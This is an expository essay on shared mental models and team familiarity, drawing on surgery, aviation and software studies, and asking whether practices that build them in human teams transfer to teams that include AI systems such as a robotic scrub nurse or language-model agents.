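# Shared mental models and familiarisation: why they do not transfer directly from human teams to human-AI teams

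## Mental models, teams and AI teammates

A shared mental model is the knowledge that leads team members to have the same, or at least compatible, expectations of their work and of each other. Psychologists introduced the idea in the early 1990s to study team training. Researchers have since used it to explain why some flight crews, surgical teams and military units can coordinate while barely speaking. Organisations that depend on such teams often train people jointly or keep crews together so that members learn how the others work. AI systems now do parts of this work, and it is an open question whether methods developed for people also work for teams that include an AI system.

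Surgery offers a small example of this coordination. The scrub nurse passes instruments to the surgeon, and an experienced nurse often has the next one ready before the surgeon asks. Svensson, Heath and Luff (2007), in *Instrumental action*, analysed these handovers. Nurses lay out the instruments with the order of the operation in mind, rearrange them when something goes wrong, and adjust how they pass each one to what the surgeon is doing at that moment. Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse–surgeon object transfer*, observed 20 operations at a British teaching hospital and studied 225 minutes of the video closely. Handovers took less than a second when the nurse stood near the surgeon and followed the surgeon's movements, but longer when the nurse stood further back and did not follow them. According to King's College London's *Handling tools and implements*, a research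 project on the same activity, even brief delays can threaten the procedure and cause tension in the team.

*Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments* (Wagner, Jourdan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm built to do part of a scrub nurse's job during keyhole removal of the gallbladder. Its only input is video from the camera inside the patient's abdomen. Neural networks identify the instruments and organs in each frame. Another network uses the sequence of frames to estimate the phase of the operation and the instrument likely to come next, and a final step checks that instrument against a table of which tools surgeons use in each phase. Because the arm is slow, the prediction has to come early, between six seconds before the current instrument leaves the picture and one second after.

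The system reached an F1 score of 71.5 percent on recordings of eight operations (F1 falls when the system misses an instrument or picks a wrong one). The scores behind that average varied widely. They exceeded 95 percent for the left of the two tubes that give access to the abdomen, where surgeons changed instruments about four times per operation, mostly between phases. The scissors scored 34 percent, because the moment for cutting depends on the patient's anatomy and on how many clips the surgeon likes to place first. The irrigator, which surgeons need on the right side when there is bleeding or smoke, scored 17 percent, but they needed it there only three times in the eight operations, so that score means little.

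The robot does well when the procedure alone determines what comes next. To match an experienced nurse in other cases, it would need to take account of the particular surgeon's habits and events outside the patient's body, neither of which it does now. It would also need to announce what it is about to hand over and accept corrections, both of which Wagner and colleagues propose as later additions, and to retain information from one operation to the next. The surgeon, too, would need to know which handovers to leave to the robot and which to ask for aloud.

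More general machines, such as humanoid robots, still lack some of the skills that surgical teams rely on. In *Humanoid robots in the operating room*, Kernbach, Brat and colleagues (2026) write that humanoids have yet to master several of these, including shared anticipation and non-verbal communication. They also report that a person remotely controlled the humanoids in early clinical trials.

### Mental models and situation awareness

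A mental model is a person's lasting, simplified knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain it and predict what it will do. The review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality in the mind, and the current theory to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird in the early 1980s. Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics, observed that nobody holds a whole city or government in their head, only selected concepts and relationships that represent it.

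A mental model can therefore be both useful and wrong. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave the example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than they need to. The habit works every time, but it comes from a poor understanding of the machine. Such knowledge is a model rather than a list of facts because people can use it to predict what will happen. A nurse, for example, can predict what the surgeon will want if the artery starts to bleed. Mental models are specific to particular settings and tend to change slowly.

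Situation awareness is knowledge of what is happening now. Mica Endsley, the engineer who developed the concept, divides it into three levels, each dependent on the one before: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a nurse notices blood on the screen, realises that a vessel has torn, and expects a call for suction.

Mental models and situation awareness both involve prediction, and authors often conflate them. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, counts the perception of current states as part of a mental model. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* separates the two, which is useful in practice. The nurse keeps her mental model of gallbladder surgery after the operation, but her awareness of this patient's bleeding ends with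 it. She uses the model to decide where to look and to fill in what she cannot see, but a good model does not guarantee good awareness. If a researcher asks a pilot and copilot what air traffic control will tell them next, a wrong answer may mean that one of them does not know the procedures, or only that he missed the last radio call. The gap between model and awareness can be even wider in an AI system. The robotic scrub nurse has a serviceable representation of the procedure but receives no input from most of the room.

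### What the members of a team share

Definitions of a team vary in wording but agree that interdependence is the main feature. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) adopt a standard definition of a team as two or more people who interact dynamically, depend on each other and adapt to each other in pursuit of a common goal. By this standard, as the National Academies point out, several people who report to the same officer but receive separate orders are not a team. A soldier also doesn't form a team with a helmet or a map, however much he relies on them.

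Team members have to keep track of both the job and each other. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, the psychologists who proposed the theory of shared mental models, suggested in 1993 that each member may hold up to four models. The surgical examples in the table are illustrative.

| Model | What it covers | An example from surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The procedure, its possible outcomes and how to handle them | The clips go on before the scissors cut |
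| Equipment | The technical systems and how they work | How to load the clip applier |
| Team | The teammates' skills, habits, beliefs and personalities | This surgeon likes an extra clip |
| Team interaction | The roles, and who tells whom what, and when | The nurse speaks up if the count of swabs is off |

Later authors usually reduce the four to two. The taskwork model combines the rows on task and equipment, and covers knowledge of the job and its tools. The teamwork model combines the rows on the team and its interaction, and covers knowledge of the members, their roles and how they deal with one another. The shorter scheme is easier to use, but an AI teammate is hard to place in it. Knowledge of how a robotic scrub nurse works belongs to taskwork because the robot is equipment, but it also belongs to teamwork because the robot has a role and something like habits. Bowers and colleagues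 place this knowledge under teamwork. In their account, getting to know an AI teammate includes learning explicitly how it processes inputs and sets priorities, which nobody has to be taught about a new human colleague.

Team members' mental models count as shared to the extent that they lead to the same or compatible expectations, although researchers disagree about how to measure that. The models need not be identical, so the surgeon does not need to know how the nurse packs the tray, and the nurse does not need to be able to do the dissection. On some matters, people only need to agree. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass on the left or on the right, provided they both pick the same side. On other matters, their beliefs must also be correct. If all the members of a crew hold the same false belief about how an aircraft behaves near a stall, they will coordinate well but take the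 wrong action.

When shared expectations are good enough, team members can adjust their actions to one another without requests or instructions. This is called implicit coordination, and the silent handover is an example.

Familiarity is a history of working with the same teammates. It differs from a shared mental model, though it may help to produce one. A nurse with twenty years' experience in theatre still has no familiarity with a surgeon she is working with for the first time. Familiarisation is any deliberate practice meant to provide the benefits of such a history, such as training together or keeping the same crew. With an AI teammate, it may involve reading about the system. Bowers and colleagues gave some participants a six-page document about the AI system they would work with, and let others practise alongside it. They also distinguish familiarisation from explainable AI, the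 research field that looks for ways to explain an AI system's decisions. Familiarisation presents such information to people so that they can build a mental model from it.

### Which AI systems are meant

An AI teammate is an AI system with its own part in interdependent work. The term does not imply that the system has a mind, and some researchers reject the word "teammate". Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use two examples from aviation to distinguish a tool from a teammate. A pilot readily trusts his life to the autopilot because it performs a fixed function that he can easily check. The same pilot would balk at having an autonomous drone replace his wingman on a dangerous mission. He would have to give up control and wonder whether the drone would help when he needed it, and whether it understood the threats as he did. These questions about shared expectations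 hardly arise with the autopilot.

The systems that researchers study under this heading differ a good deal, above all in what they can communicate and what they retain.

Decision aids, such as a program that marks suspicious areas on a scan, give a recommendation and leave the choice to a person. The program may provide a label and a confidence score, perhaps with an explanation, and it commonly treats each case separately, with no record of how the same doctor responded to the last one. Whether it contributes enough to the work to count as a teammate is debatable, but it is relevant here because its user must judge when it is likely to be right, which is a basic problem of teamwork.

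Game-playing systems and robots act on their own by following a policy, a rule that turns what the system observes into its next action. Developers often produce a policy by training a neural network on recorded examples or by trial and error, and the robotic scrub nurse contains such a network. In the experiment by Bowers and colleagues, however, the researchers wrote the rules by hand. A person and an AI system each flew a simulated aircraft in search of targets, and by default the system flew to the nearest suitable target. The person steered it with a few commands, such as an order to hold position or to search one quarter of the map. Such a partner communicates mostly through its movements. Depending on its design, a policy may continue to learn during use or stay as its developers left it.

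Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks, often with access to files and other software. Unlike game policies, they can discuss the work in ordinary language. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, give the example of a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data collection, an agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. Such an agent works from its context window, which is the text the model can process at one time, and from any files it can retrieve. These can provide a long and exact record, but Lindley and colleagues point out that a record may persist after its significance has changed, as when a plan stays in the project's files although the team has moved on from it. They use "understands" to refer only to the representations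 an agent maintains and the actions it produces.

These kinds have begun to overlap. Kernbach and colleagues describe robot systems in which one model breaks a spoken instruction into steps and another turns the steps into movement, so a future robotic scrub nurse might be both a policy and a language-model agent.

### The argument from human teams to human-AI teams

The case against a direct transfer from human teams has four premises:

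1. Shared mental models and familiarity improve the performance of human teams.
2. They do so by letting members predict, inform and correct one another.
3. These effects rest on conditions that people meet without anyone designing for them: similar minds, many channels of communication, a lasting memory of joint work, and mutual adjustment.
4. AI systems meet these conditions differently, or do not meet them.

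If all four hold, practices that build shared mental models and familiarity among people may not have the same effects when a teammate is an AI system.

The nurse who has the scissors ready is predicting what the surgeon will need. *Okay, let's talk*, a study of short debriefings after operations, gives an example of informing. An anaesthesia nurse mentioned to the surgeon before the first cut that the patient had bled a lot when she put in the drip, so the surgeon started very gently. She had to know what the information would mean to someone with a different job. Correction happens when a nurse says that a swab is missing and the surgeon stops.

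The conditions in the third premise are easy to overlook because human teams rarely lack them. A nurse can read a surgeon's hesitation partly because she knows what hesitating is like. She can draw on his tone of voice, posture and gaze as well as his words. They both remember last month's difficult case. They also adjust to each other, and he may have learned to hold out his hand a moment earlier for her than for her colleague.

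Versions of the whole argument already appear in the literature. Bowers and colleagues write that members of human teams, even highly specialised ones, inherently understand each other's behaviour and mental processes. They write that human-AI teams lack this understanding and so need deliberate familiarisation. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, attributes the difference to how people and AI systems communicate and process information. It adds that an accurate shared model is harder to maintain when a system changes its behaviour through learning.

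The difference described in the fourth premise is not always a disadvantage. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes AI teammates as constantly available and, within their capabilities, reliable in carrying out tasks, but notes that they lack the social ties that hold human teams together. A partner that always does the same thing in the same circumstances could be easier to predict than a person.

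The argument has several possible weaknesses. Familiar teams might do better because managers keep good teams together, in which case familiarity would be a result of performance and there would be less of an effect to transfer. Similar minds might also matter less than the third premise implies. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people searched the ruins with trained dogs and drones. The National Academies cite the case to show that a useful team member need not do its job as a human would. The example also supports the argument, though, because a dog and its handler work well together only after long and deliberate training. The fourth premise may hold for a game policy with no memory but fail for a language-model agent that keeps a log of every session.

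Even a practice that carries over from human teams may work for a different reason. An hour of joint training with a drone could raise a team's score simply because the operator learned the controls.

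## What shared mental models do in human teams

Shared mental models let a team coordinate without speaking. Members with similar knowledge of the work interpret an event in the same way, so they have the same expectations about what will happen next and who will deal with it. Suppose an artery starts to bleed during gallbladder surgery. Without anyone giving an order, the surgeon presses on it with an instrument, the assistant pulls the camera back to keep blood off the lens, and the nurse picks up the suction tube and loads the clip applier.

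Talking would have taken time from both speaker and listener, and in an emergency there may be none to spare. Lim and Klein (2006), who studied military teams, argue that under such pressure people have to rely on what they already know to predict their teammates' actions and coordinate their own. If the surgical team had a minute to discuss the bleeding, it could manage with much less shared knowledge.

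Silent coordination can also hide disagreement. If the nurse wrongly expects the surgeon to switch from keyhole surgery to opening the abdomen, she will reach for the wrong instruments, and neither will notice until he holds out his hand. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, point out that people who work side by side can catch such mismatches because they interact often.

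### Measuring similarity and accuracy

A researcher can test whether team members think alike by questioning each one separately about the work and comparing the answers. This is better than asking them whether they think alike, which shows only whether they believe they do. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, describe several ways to make the comparison. For pairwise ratings, the researcher lists the main concepts of a task, and each member rates how closely related every two of them are. Eight concepts make 28 pairs and fifteen make 105, so the ratings soon become tedious. For concept maps, members arrange a given set of concepts or actions, for example in the order the team should carry them out. Questionnaires with fixed scales are quicker and record what people believe, but they don't show how people connect those beliefs.

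A computer program called Pathfinder turns ratings of how closely pairs of concepts are related into a network. It keeps a direct link between two concepts only if no route through other concepts connects them more closely. Suppose a nurse rates "clips" and "artery" as closely related, and "artery" and "scissors" as closely related, but "clips" and "scissors" as only loosely related. Pathfinder then drops the direct link between "clips" and "scissors". The researcher can compare the resulting sparse map of the strongest connections with a teammate's map.

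For a simple example, take two team members, A and B, who each produce a map of the same eight concepts. A's map has 8 links, B's has 7, and 5 links appear on both. Together the maps contain 8 + 7 − 5 = 10 different links, so their similarity is 5/10 = 0.50. Identical maps would score 1, and maps with no link in common would score 0. Some overlap would occur by chance. If A and B had picked their links at random from the 28 possible pairs, they would share about two, for a similarity of roughly 0.15. (Pathfinder's own index, C, compares the maps one concept at a time and averages the results, but the idea is the same.)

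Similarity shows whether team members agree, but not whether they are right. To measure accuracy, researchers usually compare each member's map with an expert's. Suppose the expert's map also has 8 links, and A's map matches 6 of them while B's matches 3.

| Maps compared | Links in common | Different links in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 8 + 7 − 5 = 10 | Similarity 0.50 |
| A and the expert | 6 | 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 | Accuracy 0.60 |
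| B and the expert | 3 | 7 + 8 − 3 = 12 | Accuracy 0.25 |

A and B share some mistakes. They have five links in common, but only three of B's links are correct, so at least two of the shared links must be wrong. If A replaced his map with B's, their similarity would rise from 0.50 to 1.00, but A's accuracy would fall from 0.60 to 0.25. They would then predict each other perfectly and make the same mistakes. A researcher who measured only similarity would give them the highest possible score.

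Similarity and accuracy can differ this much only when accuracy is low. If two members each score 0.90 against the expert, their similarity to each other cannot be lower than 0.80. In a competent team, a high similarity score may therefore mainly reflect that everyone knows the job. The expert's map is also an imperfect standard, because experts sometimes disagree and many tasks have more than one good solution.

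### Two studies of combat teams

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested the theory on 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew a series of missions together in a computer air combat simulation. Each student separately rated pairs of items about the task and about the team, and a network algorithm calculated how similar the two students' models were. Pairs with more similar models, of the task or of the team, went on to work together better and perform better.

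The researchers also found that team process, meaning what members do together, such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up, fully mediated the effect. Similarity no longer predicted performance once they accounted for how well the pairs worked together. This is what the theory predicts, since what two people know can help their team only if it changes what they do. However, the study can't rule out that students who were good at the game both understood it in similar ways and flew better.

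Lim and Klein studied 71 military teams in the field. They used Pathfinder to map each member's taskwork and teamwork models, measured the models' similarity and accuracy, and compared the scores with experts' ratings of team performance. Teams whose members had more similar models of either kind received higher ratings, as did teams with more accurate taskwork models. The finding therefore holds for soldiers as well as for students at a computer, but it relies on the experts' judgement, and they may give extra credit to teams that look well coordinated.

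### How strong the relationship is

Since then, researchers have combined the results of many such studies in meta-analyses. Most cover "team cognition" in general, which includes shared mental models and transactive memory systems (how knowledge is divided among team members, and their knowledge of who knows what). In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) collected 65 studies and found a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) published an update under the same title with nearly twice as many studies and found a correlation of 0.35.

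A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If scores for team cognition and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 means that the team with better cognition will also perform better in about 61 percent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The average correlation was 0.30 before it was corrected to 0.35 for measurement error, which weakens observed correlations.

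The correlation between team cognition and performance varies considerably around the average. The 2017 update gives an 80 percent credibility interval of 0.16 to 0.55, which means the true correlation is estimated to fall within that range in four out of five settings. Team cognition is therefore weakly related to performance in some kinds of team and strongly related in others, but it is seldom associated with worse performance.

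The correlation between shared mental models alone and performance was 0.32 in the 2010 analysis and 0.39 in 2017. The correlation for transactive memory fell from 0.44 to 0.29, leaving shared mental models with the stronger correlation. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and dispersed and now need more common understanding. But the ranking may simply be unstable, since it reversed when more studies were added. The 2010 analysis also compared the similarity of mental models with their accuracy, and found correlations with performance of 0.30 and 0.34, too close to show that either matters more.

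The idea of shared mental models came from watching expert teams that had to act fast, and in 2010 DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected the models to matter most in action teams, such as combat units and surgical teams. But the correlation with performance was only 0.25 in action teams, compared with 0.40 in teams that mainly make decisions and 0.52 in project teams (the last from just three studies). One possible reason is that members of action teams often learn the same procedures from the same instructors. If their models hardly differ from one team to the next, the models can't explain much of the difference in performance.

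Team cognition also correlated more strongly with how well teams planned and evaluated their work (0.43) than with how well they coordinated while doing it (0.29). Only four studies measured planning this way, so the difference is uncertain. Still, it suggests that part of the benefit may arise before the work starts, because people with similar models can agree on a plan more easily. The correlation could also arise because planning sessions make members' models more similar.

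How researchers measure sharedness also affects what they find. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus's analysis of measurement methods across 23 studies found that similarity predicted team process only when the method captured how people connect concepts. Similarity correlated with team process at 0.31 when measured with Pathfinder networks and at −0.05 when measured with questionnaires. But it predicted performance about equally well whether or not the method captured those connections.

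Questionnaire scores predict a team's results but not the teamwork that should produce them, which is puzzling if shared models help teams by improving how they work together. Questionnaires may capture knowledge that helps members do their individual jobs. Some may also pick up a team's general satisfaction with itself, particularly if they include statements such as "We understand each other." However, only three Pathfinder studies and five questionnaire studies examined team process. The more careful methods are also hardest to use where researchers most want them, such as in disaster response teams, which have no time to rate 105 pairs of concepts.

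### When team cognition matters most

Niler and colleagues tried to explain why the relationship is stronger in some teams than in others. They analysed 107 studies of 7,778 teams, largely the same studies as in the 2017 update, and found the same average correlation of 0.35. They reasoned that other things also help teams coordinate. A team can follow a clear leader, for example, and people with similar backgrounds may understand each other without a shared model of the job. They therefore expected team cognition to matter most in teams that lack such substitutes.

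The table shows how the correlation between team cognition and performance varied with the kind of team. The number of studies is in brackets.

| Feature of the team | Fewer substitutes, according to the theory | More substitutes, according to the theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, ethnicity and similar traits | Mixed: 0.42 (8) | Similar: 0.32 (12) | As predicted |
| Professional background | Mixed: 0.29 (19) | Similar: 0.36 (7) | No clear difference |
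| Leadership | No clear leader: 0.35 (74) | Formal leader: 0.28 (13) | As predicted |
| Dependence on people outside the team | High: 0.41 (17) | Low: 0.32 (66) | As predicted |
| Time working together | Hours: 0.31 (30) | Years: 0.30 (9) | No clear difference |
| Working hours | Different: 0.22 (6) | Same: 0.36 (70) | Opposite |
| Location | Dispersed: 0.27 (3) | Same place: 0.35 (62) | Opposite |

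Team cognition was about as closely related to performance in teams that had existed for years as in teams that had existed for hours, even though one would expect old teammates to have routines that make a shared model less necessary.

The relationship was weaker in dispersed teams, the reverse of what Niler and colleagues had predicted. They had expected people who work apart to depend more on team cognition because they have fewer chances to notice and correct misunderstandings. They suggest that the tools these teams use may act as a substitute for team cognition. Nurses on different shifts leave notes in patient records and on whiteboards, and software developers in different countries can consult shared documents and old messages. With these records, a team may be able to coordinate even if its members' models differ.

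Niler and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that teams working in the same place at the same time more often do urgent work, such as combat or surgery, that demands more team cognition. This fits poorly with the 2010 finding that shared models were less closely related to performance in action teams than in other kinds of teams.

The evidence for substitutes is thin, though the idea is plausible. Niler and colleagues checked whether each feature still mattered after they controlled for the type of team cognition measured and the method used to measure it. Leadership and mixed membership no longer made a difference, although there were too few studies of mixed membership for a fair test. The effect of dependence on outsiders fell just short of statistical significance. The effects of working at different times and in different places held up best, and these were the ones that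 contradicted the original prediction. Niler and colleagues proposed technology as a substitute only after seeing those results, so new studies would have to test it.

If they are right, a team whose members don't share a good model could partly compensate with a clear chain of command or a good written record. Organisations could set up either for a team that includes an AI system, whether or not the system can share a mental model with people.

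### Whether shared models cause better performance

A correlation alone can't establish that shared models improve performance. Niler and colleagues acknowledge that good performance may also improve team cognition. For example, a surgical team whose operations go smoothly has more time to talk about what it is doing, and its members may learn more about each other's work. Many of the studies measured team cognition and performance at about the same time, so they can't establish which came first.

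Experiments provide only limited evidence that shared mental models improve performance. In the 2010 analysis, the correlation between the two was almost the same in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32). That makes it less likely that the relationship comes only from a peculiarity of real workplaces, such as managers giving the best teams the easiest tasks. But assigning teams to different kinds of training does not isolate the effect of shared models. Cross-training, in which members learn each other's jobs, can make their models more similar, but it also teaches each member more about the work. Either change could improve the team's results. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to make members' models more similar without making anyone more knowledgeable.

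General ability raises a similar problem. Capable people tend to learn a task correctly, and people who have learned it correctly will have similar models. They would also perform well for reasons unrelated to sharing. Studies that measure accuracy as well as similarity, as Lim and Klein did, can partly separate the effects of agreement from those of competence.

Cohesion is another possible explanation. People who like their team may talk more, and so come to think alike, and may also work harder. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimated that cohesion and team process together explained 11.6 percent of the difference in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4 percent, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. In the 2017 update the gain was 5 points. Cohesion is therefore unlikely to account for the whole relationship, though it may account for some of it.

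These estimates are limited because they combine correlations from separate meta-analyses instead of using data from a single set of teams. The correlation between team cognition and cohesion came from only seven studies. The calculation also included no measure of ability, so the 5 to 7 points may still include the effect of having more able people on the team.

In the same calculation, adding team cognition after team process explained more of the differences in performance. That would not be expected if shared models helped only by improving team process, as Mathieu and colleagues found in their simulation. Part of the increase may come from transactive memory, which the calculation also included. The usual measures of team process may also miss some silent coordination, since it leaves observers little to record. Or shared knowledge may make each person better at their own part of the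 job, whatever their teammates know. The evidence that teams with shared models perform better is therefore stronger than the evidence that silent coordination is the reason.

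## What working together before does for human teams

People can learn a job from a manual or an instructor, but they usually learn what to expect of a colleague by working with them. An organisation that depends on coordination can keep the same people together, which makes rosters harder to fill, or it can change crews freely and train everyone to work with strangers. Most airlines change crews freely, so two pilots may meet for the first time shortly before departure, fly together for a few days and then not see each other for a year. Airline flying is still very safe, so either a shared history matters less than one might think or airlines have found a substitute for it.

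### What counts as familiarity

Familiarity tends to grow alongside task experience, team tenure and liking, so it is easy to credit familiarity with their effects. Team tenure is the time a team has existed, or the time a person has belonged to it. A surgical department can be decades old and its members still unfamiliar with one another if the rota seldom puts the same two people in the same theatre. Familiarity doesn't always lead to liking either, since two pilots can know each other's habits thoroughly and not get on.

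Researchers commonly measure familiarity by counting how often each pair of members has worked together and averaging the counts. A team of four has six pairs. If all four have done twelve operations together, the average is 12. If a new nurse then replaces one of the four, the three pairs that include her score 0 and the average drops to 6, even if she has twice the experience of the nurse who left. The measure is crude because it counts a routine operation the same as an emergency, but it does distinguish familiarity with teammates from experience in the job.

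### What people learn about each other

Colleagues learn who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the idea of transactive memory in the 1980s, beginning with couples. One partner remembers when the car needs a service, the other remembers the birthdays, and each knows what to ask the other. A transactive memory system lets a team hold more knowledge than any member could alone, provided the members know accurately what the others know. A surgeon doesn't have to remember how to reset a piece of equipment if he knows that the nurse can do it. This fails if he is wrong about what the nurse can do, or if the nurse is absent.

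In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught students to assemble a radio. Some trained in the groups of three in which they would later work. Others trained individually and joined a group only for the test a week later. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer mistakes, and their members specialised more and relied more on each other's knowledge. In *Exploring the Performance Benefits of Group Training*, Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people individually but gave some groups written information about each member's skills. Those groups did about as well as groups that had trained together. Written information could therefore replace training together for a short task with a few distinct skills, but a surgical team's skills would be much harder to list.

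People who work together also form expectations of each other as individuals, which help them notice trouble. A first officer (the second in command of an airliner) who knows that a captain always asks for the flaps early will wonder why the request hasn't come. If she hasn't worked with the captain before, she can't tell whether the captain has forgotten or usually asks later.

People who work together repeatedly also develop conventions for things they only need to agree on, such as which side of the tray the scissors go on, or whether "ready" means ready to start or nearly ready.

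A shared history may also make it easier to speak up. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the pilots' actions had played a part. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error (*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*, 1994). The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration, describes why a first officer may find it hard to challenge a captain. She has to decide that the captain has made a bad decision and then choose when to say so. If his mistake is a failure to act, such as not abandoning a landing when he should, there may be no clear moment to object. She may also fear that he will take the objection as a challenge to his authority.

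A first officer who has seen a captain accept a correction has less to fear from correcting him again. But familiarity could also make her less likely to correct him, if she trusts him too much to check what he does. The NTSB's figures can't show which effect is more common.

### Tired crews and new crews

The best-known evidence on familiarity comes from a NASA study of fatigue, *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986). Twenty volunteer airline crews flew a realistic trip in a simulator. Half arrived two or three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul flying, and the other half had had at least three days off. According to Michael Schrage's book *Serious Play*, quoted on the blog Isegoria, bad weather forced the crews to abandon a landing. A hydraulic failure then forced them to choose another airport and lower the wheels and flaps manually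 while approaching it faster than normal.

The crews who had just come off duty were more tired, but an expert observer rated their performance as significantly better than that of the rested crews. This was probably because most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, while most of the rested pilots had not flown with their partners recently. Schrage reports that the researchers reanalysed the results and found that recent flying together mattered far more than fatigue. According to the NTSB's summary, the familiar crews also made fewer serious errors.

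This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The researchers divided the crews by rest, not by familiarity, and most of the tired crews had recently flown together while most of the rested crews had not. Only exceptions, such as a rested crew who had recently flown together, could separate the effects of rest and familiarity, and there can't have been many among 20 crews. The tired pilots had also just flown for three days, while the rested pilots had been off for at least as long, so some of the advantage may have come from recent practice.

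The tired crews also talked more, which is not what one would expect if familiarity helped mainly by making talk unnecessary. Perhaps people who know each other find it easier to say what they are thinking. Or perhaps even people who have worked together before have a lot to discuss when a rare combination of failures isn't covered by their routines.

### Accidents on the first day together

The NTSB looked for the same pattern in its records of 37 accidents. The captain and first officer were on their first day together in 11 of the 15 accidents for which it had that information (73 percent), and on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 for which it had that information (44 percent).

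Those percentages say little until one knows how many ordinary flights have new crews. If 73 percent of all flights had first-day crews, then 73 percent of accidents would happen to first-day crews even if newness made no difference. To compare the risks, one divides the accidents in each group by that group's share of flights. Suppose 30 percent of ordinary flights have first-day crews. Out of every 1,000 flights, 300 are first-day flights and 700 are not. The relative risk is then (11 ÷ 300) ÷ (4 ÷ 700), or about 6.4. In general, if the share of ordinary flights with first-day crews is *p*, the relative risk is:

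(11 ÷ 4) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

The table shows how much the answer depends on *p*. The last column gives the probability that at least 11 of the 15 accidents would involve first-day crews if those crews faced no extra risk.

| Ordinary flights with first-day crews | Risk on the first day compared with later days | Probability of 11 or more by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 38 times as high | Practically zero |
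| 30% | 6.4 times as high | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 50% | 2.75 times as high | About 1 in 17 |

The NTSB estimated *p* by asking airlines how long pilots stayed paired in one month of 1993. If pairings last *n* days on average, about one day in *n* is a first day. The figure was 6.8 percent at a major airline, which implies pairings of about 15 days, and 30.3 percent at a small passenger airline, which implies pairings of just over three days. No other airline supplied figures for days. If an airline changed its pairings every two days, the rate would be 50 percent, and the accident figures could then plausibly be a coincidence.

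A later study, *Crew Familiarity* (Thomas and Petrilli, 2006), supports a figure near the middle of the table. It analysed observers' records of 154 normal flights at one commercial airline and classed 31 percent of the crews as unfamiliar. It defined familiarity by whether the pilots had flown together recently, which isn't quite the same as whether they were on their first day together, and airlines differ. The NTSB's figures also suggest that first flights are riskier. Four airlines estimated that between 2.8 and 10.5 percent of flights are a crew's first, which would make a first flight about 7 to 27 times as risky as a later one.

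New crews probably were more likely to have accidents, but unfamiliarity may not have been the reason. More than half of the first officers in the accidents the NTSB studied were in their first year in that position. New first officers are inexperienced, and they often fly with strangers because they have few past partners. The NTSB also lacked information on familiarity for more than half of the accidents.

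In *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues studied 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. Pilot performance caused or contributed to 34 of them. Of the 46 accidents with the relevant information, 25 (54 percent) occurred on the first day of the crew's current pairing, and the share was almost the same whether or not the pilots had contributed. If unfamiliarity led to pilot error, first-day crews should have been more common in the accidents that pilots helped to cause. The other accidents provide a rough baseline because they should happen to new and familiar crews about as often as each kind flies.

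The check is weak, since at most 16 accidents were of the other kind. A "first day" also included crews who had flown together on earlier trips. Boss and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accident rates were higher among less familiar crews. They had no count of ordinary flights to calculate a rate from, and one of the figures they rely on is wrong. They write that 54 percent of the accidents happened during a crew's first pairing, but their results show 11 of 24, or 46 percent.

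### Surgery and software

Studies of routine work avoid the base-rate problem because they include all the jobs that teams did, not only those that went wrong. *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together* (Reagans, Argote and Brooks, 2005) examined how long more than 1,100 hip and knee replacements took at a teaching hospital. Teams whose members had more experience operating together finished faster, even after the researchers controlled for each person's own experience and the hospital's, though speed is only one part of good surgery.

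Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied patient survival in 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals, using the fact that many of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital. When a surgeon had recently operated more often at a hospital, fewer patients died there, after accounting for how ill they were. Operations at other hospitals brought no such improvement. Some of what the surgeon had learned was therefore useful only at that hospital. This could be knowledge of the nurses and anaesthetists, but also of the equipment or how the intensive care unit was run.

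Outside medicine, some of the clearest figures come from an Indian software company. In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Huckman, Staats and Upton found that its project teams did better when their members had worked together more often. Years at the company had no consistent effect, though years in a particular role did. Huckman and Staats later reported in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (2013) that a 50 percent increase in familiarity was associated with 19 percent fewer defects and 30 percent smaller deviations from budget.

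Nobody assigned these surgeons and programmers to their teams at random, so the teams that stayed together may already have been the good ones, and controlling for experience doesn't remove that problem. Still, across large samples and very different kinds of work, experience with particular colleagues goes with better results than individual experience alone would predict.

### When keeping crews together does not help

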